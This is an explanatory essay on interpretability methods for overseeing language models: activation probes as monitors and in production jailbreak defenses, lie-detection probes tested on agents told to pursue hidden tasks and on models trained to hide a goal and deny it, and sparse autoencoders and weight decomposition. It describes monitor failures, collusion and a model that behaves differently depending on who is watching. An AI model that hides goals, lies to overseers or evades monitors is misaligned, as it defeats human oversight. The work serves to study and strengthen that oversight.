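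Developers usually monitor a model by having another model read its inputs and outputs. This can fail if the monitor is weaker than the model it monitors, misses something subtle in the output or colludes with the model. A probe might still work in these cases if the model represents the relevant fact internally, for instance that the code it is writing is insecure. By early 2025 researchers had trained probes to detect jailbroken answers, false statements, code that tampers with its own tests and harmful answers set off by a hidden trigger. But as far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had shown that such probes were useful for realistic oversight.

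### Choosing the baseline

Proposals had to compare probes with strong baselines. When many labeled examples are available, the baseline should be the monitored model itself, finetuned on them as a classifier, but when there are few, it might be a model given only a prompt describing what to look for.

As with steering, the rule prevents a probe from outperforming a baseline only because it had more data. But with only twenty labels, a finetuned model may mostly memorize them, and a good prompt is a stronger baseline.

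Like a steering vector, a probe that performs worse than its baseline can still help when combined with it. In an invented example, a text monitor catches 75% of bad actions when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and a probe catches 57% at the same false-alarm rate. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the sum of their scores catches 94% with a new threshold that also flags 1% of harmless actions. A harmless action that gets a high score from one monitor usually gets an ordinary score from the other, so the sum separates harmless actions from bad ones more cleanly. But if the two monitors always err on the same cases and by the same amount, the sum catches only 66%, which is worse than the text monitor alone.

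These figures assume that each monitor's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for harmless and bad actions. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the two curves' centers for each monitor, in standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between the monitors' errors. The distance for the sum is then

$$d=\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}.$$

In the example $d_1=3$ and $d_2=2.5$, so $d$ is about 3.9 for independent errors and 2.75 for identical ones.

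### From activations to an alarm

The standard probe is a logistic regression. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the probe computes a score and converts it into a probability:

$$z_t=w\cdot h_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and offset $b$ until $p_t$ is close to 1 on bad examples and close to 0 on the rest. The model's own weights do not change.

A probe scores each token, so its scores have to be pooled to reach one decision about a whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and ten consecutive tokens in a harmful passage score 6 while the rest score −2. The mean is −1.92, because the harmless text outweighs the harmful passage. The maximum is 6, which catches the passage, but a single harmless word that scored 6 would give the same result. A compromise is to average the scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and take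 the highest average, which is 6 for the passage and −1.2 for the single word.

A probe can also learn which tokens matter. An *attention probe* has two directions, $q$ for how much weight a token gets and $v$ for what it contributes:

$$z=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}.$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six ways of pooling across tokens. Attention pooling did slightly better than the others overall, and using only the last token consistently did poorly.

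The choice of threshold matters at least as much. If a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. One that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Accuracy is therefore almost useless here. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. An operator needs to know the recall, which is the share of harmful cases caught, at a tolerable false-positive rate.

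A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many bad runs when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the bad runs with a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with a threshold set to flag 1%.

### What kind of probe Open Philanthropy preferred

Open Philanthropy preferred probes that detect a property of the model's output over ones that classify its input. A text classifier can detect dangerous requests as well as a probe can, so using a probe for this mainly saves money. But the text may not show whether the model represents its own next statement as false.

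Probes for falsehoods were of special interest, since an accurate lie detector would expose many other kinds of misbehavior. An operator could ask an agent whether it had done anything unauthorized and check whether any denial was a lie. This requires the model to represent the truth. When a model doesn't know the answer and makes one up, a probe has less of an advantage. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its own output detected such errors at least as well as probes did in every model tested above 410 million parameters.

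Open Philanthropy also preferred probes that keep a high recall when the data changes. It suggested collecting many datasets about the same bad action, training probes on a few and testing them on the others. For lying, the datasets could include deception games and cases where a model doubles down on a false statement. Earlier lie detectors often failed to carry over from one type of lie to another, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) recounts, and linear probes sometimes confused lying with negation.

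Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to try training probes *off-policy*, on examples that the monitored model did not produce. Models usually don't commit sabotage often enough to fill a training set, so it is much easier to write the transcripts, or take them from another model, and record the monitored model's activations as it reads them. But a model may represent lies differently when it reads them than when it tells them, and the probe would then work only on lies the model reads.

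### What a probe saves

In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues measured how much compute probes save. They trained probes on one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. The training examples were synthetic, and the test examples came from six other datasets, including medical records and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

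For a conversation of $S$ tokens, the attention probe needs about $2\times 8192\times S$ arithmetic operations, because each activation has 8,192 entries. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about $1.6\times10^{10}\times S$. For 1,000 tokens, the probe needs about 16 million operations and the monitor about 16 trillion, a million times as many. These figures leave out the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable when the monitored model is already running to answer the user.

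The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to prompted or finetuned language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither would be adequate as the only monitor if a false alarm directly affected the user.

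The probes improved a lot after training on as few as 32 labeled examples from the datasets used for testing, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted monitor. This result counts for little under the call's baseline rule because the researchers did not finetune the language-model monitors on the same examples, which they listed among the study's limitations.

A *cascade*, in which the probe screens every conversation and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model, worked better. A cascade that passed 40% of the conversations to a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well as that model did alone on all of them. It passed on the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, which makes sense for test sets that are half high-stakes. In real traffic, where harmful cases are rare, the median conversation is plainly harmless and the uncertain ones have scores near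 the top, so an operator would need a different way to choose which conversations to pass on.

The probe also made crude mistakes. For example, it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

Open Philanthropy suggested that probes might generalize better if they took sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as input instead of raw activations. If each feature corresponds to one concept, a probe that uses only a few features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

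Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The methods they compared this with used the raw activations.

Training many versions of an SAE and reporting only the best could easily make SAEs look good. To avoid this, the researchers simulated someone who picks a method for each task using validation data, then applies it to fresh test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. With ample, balanced data, the simulated person picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without the option. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when there were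 as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal in size.

The researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in two harder conditions, because the validation data would have been misleading there. The SAE probe did worse on average when they had flipped some of the training labels, and often generalized worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task the probe had to recognize the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, which means it mostly tracked an English expression even though its label described a concept.

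An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it pooled SAE features over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling on 60 of their tasks, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Much of this apparent advantage came from a weak baseline, because the win rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the plain probes attention pooling.

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those used for training. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

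Neither result rules out better SAEs. Current ones may be poor at finding the features that a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, from the team that ran the 113-task study, still describes a more ambitious version of SAEs as reasonable to pursue. But anyone choosing a monitoring method in 2025 had little reason to prefer an SAE to a plain probe.

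### Probes in production

Within a year of the call, two large developers reported using probes to protect their products. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The company then built a probe into its defense against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

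Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, finetuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the final score is

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score the exchange as it unfolds, and a harmful exchange may start innocently. If training pushed every token's score toward the final label, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Anthropic therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe scored harm highest. Innocent openings then have little influence on training, which still heavily penalizes high scores on harmless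 exchanges.

Anthropic tested the system in a month-long *shadow deployment*, which runs a monitor on live traffic to measure what it would do. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original version.

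The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier system, but a version with two ordinary classifiers and no probe refused only 0.036%. Compared with that version, the probe cut the defense's compute by a factor of about eight and slightly increased refusals. The evidence that it also made the defense stronger is weaker. Human attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the version with the probe and five in 569,000 attempts against the version without it, but one success is too few to establish a difference.

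A separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts provides better evidence. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier, and the two together did substantially better than either. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, as is needed for a combination to help. The classifiers had learned from similar labeled data, so the test makes the comparison Open Philanthropy's rule calls for when labels are plentiful. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

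Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to guard against cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that read only the user's input. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long prompts. Some test prompts had around a million tokens, nearly all of which were harmless computer code. The table compares several monitors on these long prompts.

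| Monitor | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe taking the maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean misses nearly everything because it dilutes a short harmful passage, as in the 1,000-token example. Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

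Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On their overall measure of error, the sliding-window probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. A cascade that consulted Flash on about 8% of requests did better than either, though the margins of error were wide. The language models were only prompted, even though the researchers had labels they could have used to finetune one, so the baseline was weaker than it could have been. The probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to be harder to recognize, compared with 21% for Flash.

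A probe also depends on the weights of the model it was trained on. When the developer updates the model, the same activation may no longer mean the same thing, and an old threshold may flag too much or too little. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) addresses this problem, which would not arise in a laboratory study of a single model.

Open Philanthropy's doubt that probes are useful in realistic settings is therefore out of date where the danger comes from users. But both companies use probes mainly as a filter that needs little compute, for content that another model could also recognize by reading the text. In its call, Open Philanthropy had the more ambitious hope of catching a model that is itself deceiving people.

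### Catching a model in a lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained several probes to detect deception. For one, they placed the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. For another, they used short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. McKenzie and colleagues cited this work as evidence that probes can reliably detect deception across varied datasets.

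In the first design's training data, the instruction always matches the label, so the probe could simply have learned to recognize the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for eight earlier probes, including those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had models answer factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-based probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862, and the role-play probe with an AUROC of 0.941.

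But in this test, all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a prompt that set up the character. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after such a prompt, the role-play probe's score fell to 0.819 and the instruction-based probe's to 0.438, which is worse than chance.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant would say, because a user receives the same misinformation whether or not the character believes it. By this definition, a flat-earther character lies when it calls the Earth flat, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs fails. One can object that the character isn't lying, in which case the probe doesn't fail. The paper's other tests don't depend on this definition. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the test compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in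 square brackets. The instruction-based probe scored 0.170 on such pairs and the role-play probe 0.393. Both usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, because they had partly learned to detect disobedience.

The researchers then trained a probe on data that included orders to answer incorrectly, so that obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. This probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and it got a perfect score on the tests they had designed the data for. They expect that other misleading correlations remain. On another model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such correlations but only 0.171 on the characters.

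Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the problem with much more varied data. With funding from Coefficient Giving, they collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, nearly all of them off-policy for the monitored models. They trained probes to detect statements that contradict the preceding text or well-known facts, then tested the probes on AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. After every action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

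On one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. The difference was larger at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the large open model Kimi K3. Results kept improving with more training data, with no sign of a limit.

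This is the best evidence so far that probes can help oversee a model's own behavior, and that off-policy training can work. However, the test conditions still differed from ordinary use. The agents had been told to misbehave, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, and the text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning. The monitors were also only prompted, although 163,000 labels would have been plenty to finetune one.

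The same study also tested probes on lies that can't be identified from the text alone. Two models give the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. Probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models trained to hide a goal. A simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

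One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so. The probe detected 94% of these lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it deals with free customers. An auditor who questioned it only as a free customer would probably miss the behavior.

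## Finding feature representations

Probes and steering vectors start from a property a researcher has already chosen, such as whether a statement is a lie. A model may also compute with variables that nobody has thought to look for. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted better ways to find these variables, since almost every attempt to understand a model's internals depends on finding them.

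The leading method in early 2025 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a form of sparse dictionary learning. Open Philanthropy considered it a significant breakthrough with several basic flaws. To be eligible in this area, a proposal had to state which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning it was trying to overcome.

Many researchers were already making small changes to SAEs, such as new activation functions and training objectives. These changes are easy to score by how well the SAE reconstructs activations, but a better score can leave the underlying flaws untouched. Open Philanthropy worried about too many people working on a small part of the problem. It accepted thoughtful modifications of SAEs but, all else equal, preferred well-motivated methods substantially different from existing ones. It also wanted researchers to test new methods on the suitable parts of SAEBench,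 a collection of benchmarks for SAEs.

### How the sparsity penalty distorts features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $h$, the encoder computes a list of numbers $z$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in the sum. Researchers call these entries *latents*, because they may or may not correspond to the features the model uses. Training minimizes

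$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The directions have length one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the latents small.

The penalty can favor the wrong dictionary even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural, and the second is 1 if the subject is a key. The correct dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "plural" and (0, 1) for "key". Now add a third direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild the activation for "keys" with 1.41 units of the new direction instead of one unit each of "plural" and "key". The table gives the penalty for each subject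 with $\lambda=0.1$.

| Subject | Activation | Penalty with two directions | Penalty with three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| key | (0, 1) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| keys | (1, 1) | 0.200 | 0.141 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations, but the larger one has a lower penalty, so training favors it. The encoder can achieve this lower penalty by computing the plural latent as $h_1-h_2$, which is 1 for "dogs" and 0 for "keys". The model represents the plural the same way in both cases, but the SAE's plural latent no longer activates on "keys".

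In this pattern, called *feature absorption*, a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on inputs that fit both. Someone who read the texts that activate the plural latent would find dogs, cats and tables, label it "plural subject" and have no reason to suspect an exception. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where a latent for words starting with a certain letter did not activate on some of those words. A monitor that relied on a latent labeled "deception" could similarly miss some cases of deception.

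With more directions, the SAE can reduce the penalty by the same amount for dogs, tables and every other plural noun that the model represents separately, so the general latent is no longer needed. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and it means that the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active at once, but splitting still helps them stay within that limit, because "keys" needs one latent with the larger dictionary and two with the correct one.

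### Errors, parts of parts and features that are always on

The penalty also makes reconstruction worse. If the correct value of a latent is 1, the loss with $\lambda=0.1$ is $(1-z)^2+0.1z$, which is lowest at $z=0.95$. The SAE therefore underestimates the latents it uses. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage, but substantial reconstruction errors remain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test in which an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Open Philanthropy noted that these errors didn't seem to be going away and that what SAEs leave out appears to matter to how the model works.

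Leask and colleagues (2025) found that splitting latents by using a bigger dictionary doesn't reduce them to the smallest units of the model's computation. When they trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary, a latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others were more specific versions of what it already had. Since small dictionaries miss information and large ones contain latents that can be broken down further, there may be no size at which an SAE finds the model's own units.

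SAEs also assume that each feature is absent most of the time, which may be false for some features. Every token has a position in the text, for instance, so a position feature is relevant on every token and the SAE incurs the sparsity penalty each time. The constant $b_d$ can account for the average position but not for the differences between positions. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look for non-sparse features that SAEs miss and for methods that find them without labels. It also suggested ways to merge the narrow latents produced by feature splitting back into general ones.

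### Features that are not single directions

An SAE can work only as well as the *linear representation hypothesis* behind it. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every feature has one fixed direction $d_i$ and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h=b+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Days of the week are a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Friday. If the days are evenly spaced, adding two days means rotating by two-sevenths of a full turn. One direction isn't enough for this, because a point on a circle has two coordinates. An SAE could assign a separate latent to each day and reconstruct the activations well, but the list of seven latents would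 not show that Sunday is next to Monday. The problem of feature geometry is that the arrangement of the directions contains information that the dictionary leaves out.

The circle is a fairly mild exception because it lies in a flat plane, and a linear probe with two outputs could read both coordinates. Open Philanthropy called the evidence for nonlinear representations weak in language models and strong in other architectures. For the latter, it cited Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. These networks read one item at a time and update a running memory. Some of them stored successive items at different scales instead of in different directions, much as the number 3.14 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4. To read the second digit, one has to remove the first, so no fixed direction stands for "the second item is 1".

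Anthropic found a more complicated shape in 2025, when it studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents it along a curve (a type of *manifold*) that bends through several dimensions, with similar counts close together. Each dictionary latent covered a stretch of the curve, so the latents gave a usable description of the count but split one variable into many pieces.

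A feature may also seem nonlinear because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and used a nonlinear probe to read whether each square held a black or a white piece. Nanda and colleagues later showed that the model represented the board linearly, and that a linear probe was enough if it classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted examples of nonlinear features for which this kind of alternative explanation would be hard to defend.

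### Checking whether the probe invented the feature

Searching for nonlinear features requires more powerful probes, which may learn to compute a property that the model doesn't represent. Open Philanthropy called this *probe hallucination*. A flexible enough probe could compute the property from other information about the input in the activations, so its accuracy would reflect the probe's abilities more than the model's.

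Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this problem. Suppose a probe has to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, researchers give every word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorized which label belongs to which word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

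$$S=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose a linear probe predicts parts of speech with 95% accuracy and random labels with 70% accuracy. Its selectivity is the difference, 25 percentage points. A nonlinear probe might reach 97% and 92%, for a selectivity of only 5 points. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe does almost as well on random labels.

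The second control keeps the real labels but takes the activations from a suitably randomized model. Even a network with random weights preserves information about its input words, and the words alone are often enough to guess the part of speech. If the linear probe from the example still got 88% there, only 7 points of its 95% accuracy would depend on what the model learned in training. This control can catch a problem that random labels miss, since a probe that is bad at memorizing can still succeed when the property is easy to read from the input.

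Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to check that a proposed representation generalizes to new data and that changing it steers the output in the expected way. It placed work on probes that detect something the model doesn't represent in other research areas, because such probes don't reveal how the model computes. They can still be useful for monitoring. For example, a probe might recognize a jailbreak that the model doesn't represent as one.

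SAEs don't do well on the randomized-model control either. When researchers trained them on transformers (the architecture of most language models) with random weights, the resulting latents often looked about as interpretable on standard measures as those from trained models. This may be because the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. An SAE can then find sensible categories of text without finding anything the model does with them. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores don't measure how many.

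### Decomposing the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that researchers may never find a model's true features by studying one set of activations at a time. They proposed dividing up the weights instead. The guide called this approach promising and cited *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which had introduced the first such method a few weeks before the call.

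Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and divides it into components:

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c.$$

The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. To train them, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the $k$ largest contributors. It then adjusts the components so that this partial network gives the same output as the full one. A fact such as the color of the sky might be spread over several layers, but removing its component should not affect unrelated inputs.

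Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they could work out what the components should be. In a network that represented 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components had almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), but they were about 6.5% too short, much like SAE latents. APD also separated 100 functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons, though some components partly mixed two functions. The method had little chance of scaling to a language model because every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and because the results depended heavily on $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

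Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into many *subcomponents* of the simplest possible kind, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. It also replaces the fixed $k$ with a small network that predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is the predicted importance, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

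$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent with $g_c=1$ always stays at full strength. One with $g_c=0$ can end up at any strength, and the output should remain the same.

This requirement works against feature splitting. As a simplified example, suppose a network uses a single weight of 3 for text about both dogs and cats. A decomposition into narrow components could have one component of 3 for dogs and another of 3 for cats, but these would sum to 6, so it would need a third component of −3. On text about dogs, it would mark only the first as important. The other two could then take any strength, so the effective weight would vary between 0 and 6 instead of staying at 3. A single component of 3 avoids this problem.

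On the network with 40 features, SPD's subcomponents had the correct direction and were only about 1% too long. SPD also decomposed a slightly more complex network, which APD could not do. For the network with 100 functions, APD had divided one of the weight matrices into about 100 parts, but in SPD's decomposition it worked as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. They had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so even a network built for testing doesn't always provide an undisputed ground truth.

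The third method, VPD, comes from the 2026 work on language model parameters cited above. It makes the test stricter by also searching for the strengths that damage the output most. In the example with dogs and cats, random strengths give the right weight on average, and their errors could partly cancel out across many components. An adversarial search would turn the second component fully on and the third fully off, making the weight 6.

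Most of the same researchers, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible subcomponents. The model used about 10,000 of these, and an average of 205 were active at each token. Many had a recognizable role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be". Together they let the model recognize phrases such as "it is" by influencing *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. These subcomponents were spread across more than one of the parallel units, called heads, in an attention layer. Earlier methods that work on activations had struggled with such cases.

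VPD was also less affected by the flaw that makes SAE dictionaries arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. At equal sparsity, VPD also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but the advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same objective.

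The decomposition is still far from complete. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. Its resistance to the adversary was also limited. The researchers measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and was about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. It rose from 0.8 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 25 after 160. They argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable, but a user who wants to rely on these subcomponents as the model's real parts would need to know how much resistance is enough.

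Compute is another obstacle, since 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the compute needed by looking only for components that handle chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. For safety work, targeted recovery may be more realistic than decomposing an entire model, but researchers have to know which inputs matter.

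### Back to individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed such mixtures to *superposition*, in which unrelated features share neurons.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. They used neurons from a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Unlike SAE latents, these neurons don't require training a second network or choosing a dictionary size.

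*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, went further in October. Cammarata had helped establish the older view, and now argues that it rested on misread evidence. The original image model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, at least 99% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also studied *neuron poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

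On this account, most neurons that seem to respond to arbitrary mixtures of inputs first responded to one thing and then to others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs could easily mistake them for unrelated concepts.

The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. Cammarata's colleagues provided firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, the "experts", for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written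 description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. But the passages it had to rule out were random text, which is much easier to reject than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

Anthropic's contribution changes what counts as a neuron's job. Each time a neuron activates, it adds the same fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by the strength of its own activation $a$:

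$$h\leftarrow h+a\,w.$$

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at both the texts that activate the neuron and what $w$ does to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a passage about a password cracker and on another about the Bible. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

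This resembles the SAE steering finding that a label based on a latent's inputs can be a poor guide to its effect. It also shows how much the dispute depends on definitions. A neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts has one function if defined by its output and two if defined by its inputs. Predicting when the neuron activates still requires knowing about both contexts.

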